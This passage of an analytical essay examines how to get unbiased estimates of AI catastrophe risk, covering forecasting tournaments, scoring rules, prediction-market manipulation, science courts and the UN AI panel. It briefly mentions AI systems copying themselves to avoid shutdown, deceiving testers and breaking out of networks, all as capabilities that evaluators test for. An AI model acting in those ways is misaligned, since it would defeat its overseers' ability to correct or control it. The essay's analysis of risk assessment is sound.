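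The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe of any kind, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI.

Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially moved the other in four months. Practical problems may partly explain this. In comments under the announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and participants complained of slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username.

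People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster would explain this pattern better than a stake in AI in particular. So would ties to effective altruism, which is concerned with all these risks. Those ties were much more common among the specialists.

### What the first results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. It reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

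But the two groups made different mistakes. This table shows the probability each gave to what happened on four questions about AI. The first three concern scores on standard tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and understanding long passages (QuALITY).

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
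| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these questions, the specialists gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Those ratios shouldn't be multiplied, because all four results reflect the same surprise that AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected. On climate technology, the superforecasters did better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The superforecasters seem to expect less change than specialists do, which made their forecasts more accurate when a technology progressed slowly and less accurate when it progressed quickly.

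The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Weighting the participants by accuracy would therefore have done little to settle whether 1% or 6% was the better estimate of extinction risk. The test was fairly weak, because it used only 38 questions and most participants were about equally accurate, but it is one of the few direct attempts to find out whether short-term forecasting skill is related to estimates of extinction risk.

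### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

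The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many participants said the changes they made weren't due to the project's arguments.

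One of the four explanations the institute considered for the gap was that the participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. The institute found moderate evidence against this, partly because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the report partly disagreed, because the concerned group began its own summary with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left it out.

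Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. To test this, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their estimates a good deal. One of the strongest was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet for the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%.

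An example helps explain why cruxes close so little of the gap. Suppose a concerned expert who puts the risk at 25% would move to 30% if the testers found this ability and to 17.5% if they didn't. She thinks there is a 60% chance they will find it, so on average she expects to stay at 25%. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 10% expects her to drop to about 19% on average. If he also thought it was 60%, he would expect her to stay at 25%. A crux can therefore bring the groups much closer only if they disagree about the near future, which they mostly didn't.

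They disagreed more about the longer term, which was the third explanation. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median date when they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The two groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

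The fourth explanation was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to many large animals since humans arrived and was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Neither outlook obviously comes from money or reputation, although the institute lists motivated reasoning among the things that might keep such groups from agreeing.

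Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the exercise can't show how often informed people fail to converge. But it suggests that superforecasters given ample time with the arguments won't necessarily end up between the two sides, where people might expect a neutral expert to be.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

Much of this is now old, since the sceptics and the concerned group were arguing a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reported few differences between superforecasters and experts, though where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress.

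It also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Like Field's survey, this gives no sign that working in industry shifts people's answers. But the questions were mostly about how fast AI will progress and spread, and someone who owns AI shares could want to believe in both fast progress and low risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. Those leaders may know more than the panel, or they may be promoting their companies.

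Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On one of the panel's most recent risk questions, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

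How fast AI develops before 2030 strongly affects the median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20% and 9% from 2022, because they cover only catastrophes caused by AI and assume a particular pace of progress. Superforecasters and specialists may also still disagree about events that kill billions, even though they agree about events that kill 50 people.

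### Are superforecasters neutral?

One reader of the adversarial collaboration argued that the two sides had very unequal stakes. If the concerned specialists are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That seems broadly correct, and it supports letting superforecasters weigh the evidence.

Superforecasters still have a reputation to protect, and it rests on a particular way of thinking. They earned it on questions that mostly resolved within two years, where it is often correct to expect little change. That habit can bias an estimate as much as owning shares can, and it would lead them to underestimate the chance of an unprecedented event. The results on AI up to 2025 fit this explanation, but the climate results show that the same habit is sometimes right.

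The title of superforecaster is also a business asset. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, has a commercial interest in how soon AI will replace them. In February 2026 the institute published a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary lacked the nuance of the full report. The company may well be right, but it is hardly a neutral judge.

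Appointers would still have to choose among forecasters with excellent records, and they could probably get a high or a low estimate through that choice. A commenter on the 2022 tournament listed several forecasters and groups with outstanding records, including the team Samotsvety, who estimated a higher risk of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that wishful thinking might have influenced the selection.

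In both the tournament and the collaboration, superforecasters were one side of a disagreement and argued for their own estimates, sometimes with a strong team identity. Neither tested them as integrators in the strict sense, who hear both sides and then judge, as the evaluators in a seismic study do. Giving them that role might produce different results.

### AI systems as integrators

An AI system can also build a forecasting record, and much faster than a person can. Several companies take a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT and add a *scaffold*, a program that guides it through research and prompts it to consider a question from several angles. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes asking one such system, FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its forecast was 7%, which took five minutes,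 cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

Sources disagree about how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in each quarterly comparison from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that professionals still led individual systems on a current leaderboard. It questions studies that claim parity after testing AI on already resolved questions, because the systems may have come across the answers. Astral Codex Ten rates the systems more highly, noting that Preseen's came third in a spring 2026 tournament with about fifty questions. It considers the best people and the best systems too close to tell apart, a conclusion based partly on extending a trend and on companies' claims about their own products.

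Comparisons with superforecasters can also be unfair to the AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update on ForecastBench, objected that it compares a single model's forecast with the median of a group of people. In the 2022 tournament, taking a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so this comparison puts the AI at a considerable disadvantage.

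An AI system's accuracy on elections and wars is also the wrong kind of record for judging its estimates of catastrophe, as it was for people. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, with checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, and he acknowledged that it was convenient to start doubting them then. He may still be right, but a minister who disliked an AI system's estimate of catastrophe could make the same argument.

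An AI system owns no shares and needs no grants, but its developer has a large stake in the policy and decides what the system learns from and which answers to reward during training. The developer could bias the system's estimates unintentionally, for example by rewarding answers that sound calm. The system has also learned from human writing about AI, so it may repeat the views of whichever camp wrote most. If several forecasting products use the same underlying model, their agreement is little more evidence than a single answer, for the reason Goldman gave about followers of a single expert.

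Some political scientists already publish AI forecasts alongside human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) covers six events that the group had also asked experts to forecast, and shows the experts' forecasts both as given and corrected for pessimism. That correction needs a record of past errors, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

An analyst can run experiments on an AI system that would be impossible with people. To test whether it favours its developer, she could describe the same safety failure a thousand times, changing only the name of the company responsible, and ask each time how likely a disaster is. The system wouldn't remember its earlier answers, so any consistent difference would come from the name. This is Spamann's method with a far larger sample. The test would not detect a system that underestimated the danger from every company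 by the same amount.

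## Can interested experts be made to reveal what they know?

An analyst can change what a human expert gains by answering, even though she can't erase the expert's memory and ask the same question a thousand times. She could pay enough for accuracy to outweigh the expert's other interests. Or she could bring together experts with opposing interests, so that each exposes what the other would prefer to hide.

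### Paying for accuracy

The *quadratic scoring rule* is a common way to reward accurate probabilities. An expert reports a probability *r* for some event. The analyst pays her *k*[1 − (1−*r*)²] if the event happens and *k*[1 − *r*²] if it doesn't, where *k* sets the size of the payments. If she believes the probability is *p*, reporting *r* instead lowers her expected payment by *k*(*r*−*p*)². She therefore does best to report *p* if she cares only about the payment.

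Now suppose that she also gains *a* × *r* from the policy that follows her report. She will choose the *r* that maximises *ar* − *k*(*r*−*p*)². Setting the derivative, *a* − 2*k*(*r*−*p*), to zero gives

*r* = *p* + *a*/(2*k*).

Larger payments shrink the exaggeration but never remove it. If *a* is $1 million, each percentage point she adds to her report is worth $10,000 to her. With a *k* of $10 million, she reports five points above her true belief. The analyst needs a *k* of $50 million to reduce that to one point. A shareholder who gains from a low figure has a negative *a*, and if it is −$1 million, he subtracts as many points as she adds.

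At that size, an expert who reports 5% collects about $49.9 million if the event doesn't happen and $4.9 million if it does. The analyst could subtract a fixed $49.9 million from both payments without changing the incentives, but the expert would then owe $45 million if the event happened, and few could pay that.

An error of one point is also large when the probability is small. An expert who believes 0.5% would report 1.5%, and reducing the exaggeration to a tenth of a point would take a *k* of $500 million. A logarithmic rule pays *k* times the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It penalizes the same error more heavily when the probability is near zero, so for reports of about 1%, a *k* of $10 million would be enough to keep the exaggeration to a tenth of a point. But an expert who had said 1% would lose $46 million if the event happened.

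If the analyst knew *a*, she could use small payments and subtract *a*/(2*k*) from the report. But to know *a*, she would need to put a dollar value on everything the expert stands to gain, including benefits to the expert's reputation and cause.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) describes how an expert's other stakes can distort the probabilities she reports. It considers stakes in the event itself, as when an expert owns shares that would collapse after an AI accident. She will still report honestly if she values every dollar equally. But most people value a dollar more after losing money, so being paid after the accident is especially attractive. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the accident, and the payments for her forecast are small, she does best under the quadratic rule by doubling the odds, reporting 18% when she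 believes 10%.

Policy decisions often depend on a threshold, so a small lie can have a large effect. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster for accuracy and deduct whatever he gains from the mayor's decision, so that he has nothing to gain by influencing it. Boutilier also proves that any payment scheme that makes honesty the best choice must include this deduction.

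The forecaster might refuse to take part on those terms. To be sure of his cooperation, the mayor may have to offer him as much as he could lose from an unwelcome decision. If a licensing rule would cut the value of a researcher's shares by $1 million, a government might have to pay her up to $1 million for an honest forecast that led to the rule. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker who can't compel experts to take part should look for those whose interests are small or similar to her own. Such experts are hard to find on AI.

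The mayor also needs to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. Boutilier shows that uncertainty about this limits how honest the reports can be. Suppose a government knows an expert's gain to within $100,000 and uses a quadratic rule with a *k* of $10 million. In the worst case, she could still profit from a lie of up to ten percentage points. She would lie only if it changed the decision, so the risk of a lie arises only when her belief is near the threshold, where the two decisions are about equally good. Boutilier therefore expects the harm to be limited. But the harm grows with the stakes. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a government that wrongly approves a system whose risk is one point above the threshold can expect to lose at least $100 billion.

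### Forecasts of extinction

Nobody can collect a payment after human extinction. Under the quadratic rule, the expert can therefore be paid only if humanity survives, in which case the analyst owes her *k*(1 − *r*²). That payment is largest when *r*, the risk she reports, is zero, so an expert who wants the money should report zero whether she believes the risk is 1% or 50%.

The analyst could instead pay experts in advance and ask them to repay the money with interest if humanity survives. An expert who sees a 20% chance of extinction within 25 years should be willing to take $100 now and promise to repay up to $125. An expert who sees a 1% chance should promise no more than $101. These repayments amount to interest of about 0.9% and 0.04% a year, and the rates people would accept differ by far more than that because some need cash more badly than others.

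Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say about the same question, so that the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them. In one of two studies, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary rewards based on outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

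Reciprocal scoring lets the analyst reward experts without waiting for the outcome, but it doesn't remove their stakes. Suppose two teams of company researchers each gain from a low estimate, and the analyst rewards each for predicting the other's answer. The earlier formula still applies, with the other team's expected answer in place of *p*, so each team reports slightly less than it expects from the other. If both teams understand this, each keeps lowering its answer to stay below the other's, and no answer above zero is stable. If a team of safety advocates replaces one of the company teams, the two answers can settle one percentage point apart, but the same gap could be between 2% and 3% or between 40% and 41%.

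The method also discourages people from using evidence that only they have. A researcher who has seen an alarming test result should ignore it when predicting what colleagues who haven't seen it will say. This is a problem for a decision-maker who consulted her because she knew about such results.

### Moving the price in a prediction market

A prediction market rewards accuracy without an analyst setting each payment. If a share pays $1 when an event happens and traders think the chance is 7%, the share should cost about seven cents. A trader with a stake in the policy could buy shares to raise the price, but other traders could then profit by selling until the price fell back.

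Early experiments suggested that this correction works well. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders in a laboratory market a reason to push the price up, and the other traders compensated, so the price was no less accurate. Camerer (1998) placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and later cancelled them, which had no visible effect after about 20 minutes.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found much more lasting effects. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a website whose traders bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly chose whether to buy enough shares to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices fell from about 10 points at the start to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after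 60 days.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and no five-point shift cost more than about $2 at the rate for charity gifts. Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the week after the bets, prices moved back 33% of the way in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. Recovery also seemed faster when Metaculus, another forecasting site, had published an estimate for the same question, though this could be due to chance.

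Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of manipulation last partly because traders learn from the price. A trader who sees the price rise may assume that someone else knows something and raise her own estimate. In a simulation where traders trusted the price completely, it never recovered from the manipulation.

A smaller experiment with money that traders could withdraw gave similar results. The researchers spent an average of $15.72 to move each of 110 prices by four points. A large market would cost far more to move, but an expert with $1 million at stake could also spend far more.

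A market on AI catastrophe would be relatively easy to manipulate. Traders would have little outside evidence to check the price against, and most would not want to tie up their money for decades. Rasooly and Rozzi suspected that very long-running markets would be easier to manipulate, but left them out of their study because such markets are less representative. In a market on extinction, the winning shares would be worthless to their owners, so traders would have no financial reason to buy them and correct a price that was too low.

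### Rivals with evidence anyone can check

A decision-maker can try to use the conflict between experts' interests instead of paying experts to act against them. Suppose a company has run four safety tests, and one had a worrying result. The company could withhold that result from the minister, but it couldn't fake a better one because the minister's staff can check the records. If a critic who wants stricter rules also has the worrying result, the critic will tell the minister.

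Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this kind of rivalry is enough. Whenever the minister is about to decide differently than she would with all the facts, at least one informed party has to prefer the fully informed decision and be able to prove the missing facts. That party will then speak up. The minister doesn't have to be sophisticated or know anyone's motives.

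The minister can sometimes learn as much from one company, but only if she treats silence as a bad sign. Suppose a test gives a safety score from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the company can show its score or keep it secret. If she assumed that a secret score was average, or 5.5, any company with a 6 or better would show it. A secret score would then be between 1 and 5, averaging 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only a company with a score of 1 has nothing to gain by showing it.

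A minister can treat a company's silence as a sign of bad results only if he or she knows that the company ran the test. Otherwise the company can say that it has no result to show. A rule requiring companies to register tests before running them would make silence more informative.

Rivalry between AI experts probably meets only some of Milgrom and Roberts' conditions. Company researchers and safety advocates often want different policies, but the advocates usually don't have the companies' internal results. Employees who have them may share their company's interest in keeping them private. Giving outside testers access to the systems would help, especially if the testers didn't depend on the companies for future contracts.

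### Advice that nobody can check

An adviser often can't prove her view. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who can say anything without having to prove it or being penalized for lying, a setting known as cheap talk.

Suppose a minister wants the strictness of a rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the danger. She initially thinks every level of danger is equally likely. Her adviser knows the exact level but wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants. For each of them, the loss from a rule grows with the square of its distance from the strictness they prefer. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to the truth. The minister would learn to subtract 0.1 and the adviser would respond by adding more, so the adviser can't credibly report an exact figure.

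Vague messages can survive. Say the adviser tells the minister only whether the danger is below or above some level *x*. After hearing "low", the minister chooses the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. After hearing "high", she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1+*x*)/2. For the adviser to be honest on both sides of *x*, she has to be indifferent between the two messages when the danger is exactly *x*. The strictness she wants at that point, *x* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the minister's two choices:

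*x* + 0.1 = (2*x* + 1)/4, which gives *x* = 0.3.

The minister chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the danger is 0.25, the adviser wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so she truthfully says "low". If the danger is 0.35, she wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "high". With a bias of 0.1, no arrangement with three or more messages works. For other biases, the table gives the largest possible number of messages and the minister's typical error when the adviser uses that many.

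| Adviser's bias | Most messages possible | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

If there is only one message, the adviser always says the same thing and the minister learns nothing. Even two messages can be useful. With a bias of 0.1, they reduce the typical error from 0.29 to 0.18. But a minister who hears "7.3%" from an adviser with a large stake should probably take it to mean only "fairly low".

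In the model by Krishna and Morgan (2001), a policymaker gains nothing by consulting a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first. A second expert with the opposite bias does help, and letting the two rebut each other sometimes brings out everything they know. These results assume that both experts know the truth and that the policymaker knows their biases, which are strong assumptions in the case of AI.

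Battaglini (2002) found in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that a minister may be able to learn everything two biased experts know if the policy has more than one part. For example, she might have to decide how strict an AI rule should be and how to divide a testing budget between cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company researcher may want a weaker rule but not care how the budget is divided. A biologist whose laboratory would get some of the money may not care how strict the rule is. The minister can ask each expert only about the part on which they have no bias. The method doesn't work for a single probability of catastrophe, because any bias can only push the number up or down.

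Estimates of AI risk fall between the two kinds of model. Staff can check whether a safeguard failed, how often a system deceived its testers, or whether a company left out a result, but nobody can check how much we can learn about much stronger systems from tests on today's, or what probability the evidence as a whole supports. A decision-maker should therefore press interested experts hard for the evidence behind their estimates and put less weight on the estimates themselves. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, eight weeks of argument barely changed either side's views, as we would expect if most of the disagreement was about things nobody could check.

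### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz designed a public procedure for testing rival experts' claims. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to an article Kantrowitz published in 1967, when governments mostly relied on scientific advisory committees. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and that the public couldn't hold them accountable. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, stop people from acting as both advocate and judge, and publish the findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the procedure.

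The sociologist Allan Mazur had independently proposed something similar. In his version, judges might decide whether a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity.

In 1976 both men served on a White House task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, that planned the procedure in detail. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the organisers would choose between them much as a government chooses contractors. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge them one by one. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) thought the resulting list of agreed facts would be useful even if the dispute went no further.

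The two sides would then argue about the remaining claims at a public hearing and cross-examine each other. A referee, a scientist advised by a lawyer, would keep order. The judges would rule on each disputed claim or say that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. They could suggest research to settle a claim, but they would not recommend a policy.

The task force's way of finding neutral judges was to use "established experts in areas adjacent to the dispute". The judges couldn't work on the disputed question or have an obvious bias. For example, a statistician, a chemist and a specialist in infectious disease might judge a dispute about radiation and cancer. They would all understand scientific evidence but have no career in radiation research to protect.

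Critics doubted that such judges existed. Jurs reports that Richard Talbott thought the plan contradicted itself, because anyone competent to understand the dispute would probably already have firm views about it. Dorothy Nelkin also thought that nobody could choose judges who had no predisposition. The task force wanted scientific agencies to choose the judges together, but those agencies could have their own stakes.

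A court on AI risk could draw its judges from computer security, statistics, and aviation or nuclear safety. A security engineer could judge whether a company had properly tested a system's ability to break out of a network, but she would be less qualified to say whether the result would hold for a much more capable system. Judges from adjacent fields are therefore more useful for checking particular pieces of evidence than for estimating the overall risk. They might also have a stake in the policy, for example if their employers sell services to AI companies.

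### Attempts to use the court

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter, who had just defeated Gerald Ford, had supported the general idea during the campaign, but his administration had other priorities. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes Kantrowitz's explanation that elected officials didn't want an institution that would limit how they presented the facts.

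In 1977 the governor of Minnesota, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions that divided scientists, but not after a dispute had spread to the general public. The dispute over AI risk has spread that far, so a court might do better with a technical question that few people outside the field have heard of.

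Kantrowitz, the chief promoter of the science court, claimed two successes from the same period. He said the threat of such a court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Neither case was the full public trial that the task force had planned.

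Mazur ran a smaller test at Syracuse University, using the dispute over whether the fields around power lines were dangerous. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who thought they were, gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and impossible to test. Becker and Marino revised the list, and the opponents found it much better. The two sides had spent three years in the controversy and testified at the same hearings, but they had never discussed their disagreements directly.

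Kantrowitz also held hearings at universities on the chemical leaks at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Mazur reports that in all these trials the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and that the available data couldn't settle any of the disagreements that remained. He came to think that the court didn't need judges, because they could only say that nobody knew the answer. A referee could help the two sides write the lists of agreed and disputed facts.

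That conclusion seems reasonable for a university seminar but may not hold where one side benefits from delay. Thomas Field argues that people who like the current situation have little reason to bargain unless they might lose something. He therefore thinks the process may need a third party with the power to declare the evidence inadequate. For example, if the law allowed companies to release AI systems until somebody proved them dangerous, a finding that nobody knows would let the companies keep releasing them.

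Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. The winners apparently thought a hearing could only weaken their position. A voluntary court on AI risk would probably have the same problem, and a company that stayed away could withhold its test results. A government would need the power to require attendance and evidence.

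### Facts, values and Pamuk's citizen jury

The strongest attacks on the science court were aimed at its attempt to exclude values. Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is already a political judgement. For example, a court that asked only whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon would leave out people who worry more about unemployment or gradual loss of control. Other critics feared that the public would treat the judges' rulings as final, and that researchers with minority views would lose their funding. A 1993 federal report issued under Vice President Al Gore attributed the idea's failure largely to doubts that anyone could separate scientific issues from policy issues.

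Mazur called this objection a red herring. He said that in the trials it was always possible to ask whether the Love Canal chemicals had made people ill without asking what the government should do for the residents. He accepted that values affect all human discussion, and wanted only to remove the bias that leads people who favour different policies to report different facts.

Mazur helped design the court, and the trials were informal, so this isn't independent proof that it would work under pressure. His reply is fairly convincing about the wording of questions. But Douglas's pathologists had a purely factual question and still had to make choices about borderline tumours. A science court could at least make each side explain where it had drawn the line.

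The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would drop the attempt to separate facts from values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she calls Kantrowitz's version "a fairly elitist institution" because only scientists took part. Her court would consider a policy question with two clear sides, such as strict or looser Covid-19 lockdowns. Scientists would argue for each side and question each other about their evidence and its uncertainty. A jury of randomly selected citizens would then choose between the policies, using their own political beliefs as well as what they had heard.

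Pamuk thinks open disagreement could also protect public trust. Early in the pandemic, American health officials told the public that masks didn't help, and people heard little about the scientists who disagreed. She believes this made the later advice to wear masks harder to accept. When scientists argue in public, she says, people can also see how far the disagreement extends. But she admits that some people might conclude that scientists can't agree on anything.

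A randomly chosen jury would contain few people who worked for AI companies or safety charities, though many jurors might worry about their jobs or own shares through a pension. Choosing jurors by lot would also prevent a minister from filling the panel with allies, although someone would still have to choose the question and the advocates. But like Goldman's novice, the jurors would have little ability to tell a good technical argument from a well-delivered one. Pamuk agrees that her court would need a public with a better understanding of science, but she doesn't think jurors would need doctorates.

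Her jury also wouldn't produce a probability. A juror who put the risk at 1% could vote for a rule because it was cheap, while another who put it at 20% could vote for the same rule because she was frightened.

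## How do international AI panels deal with their members' interests?

Pamuk would draw lots to find jurors with little at stake. Governments that want advice on AI have usually appointed prominent experts, many of whom have obvious stakes, and asked them to declare their interests. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations created it to give every government a summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military uses of AI.

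### The UN panel's rules

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted on 26 August 2025. The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a government. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

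The resolution doesn't specify who reviews members' declarations of interest, whether the public can see them, or when a member must stay out of a discussion. Candidates also have to decide for themselves which interests might affect their impartiality. A shareholder would presumably list her shares, but a professor who has spent ten years arguing publicly that AI could, or could not, end humanity might not consider that a conflict.

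The limit of two members per affiliation is also weaker than it looks. Twenty companies could fill all forty seats with two employees each. The limit would allow ten members from ten institutes that all depended on one foundation.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains some of these gaps in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. On the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs decide them. The panel's members elect these chairs from among themselves, so the people who write and apply the rules are also subject to them.

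Oweke's side wanted governments to have more say, so he has a position to defend, but the text of the resolution supports his account. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Keeping governments out removes one set of interests, but it also leaves no outside body to supervise how the panel handles the rest.

### Who joined the panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended forty of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, despite objections from the United States and a complaint from Ukraine about one nominee. Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026) and said that members would act independently of any government, company or institution (SITA, *Maria Ressaová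 a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*).

Oweke counts four of the forty members whose main job is at a large American technology company. SITA named two of the nominees who worked for such companies, Joelle Barral and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse. Barral leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Tadesse is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health. Serving in a personal capacity should stop their employers from instructing them, but those employers still pay their salaries.

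Because the panel produces written findings, one persuasive or stubborn member may be able to soften a sentence that most of the others would have left alone. If the panel instead took the median of its members' estimates, four members out of forty could hardly move it.

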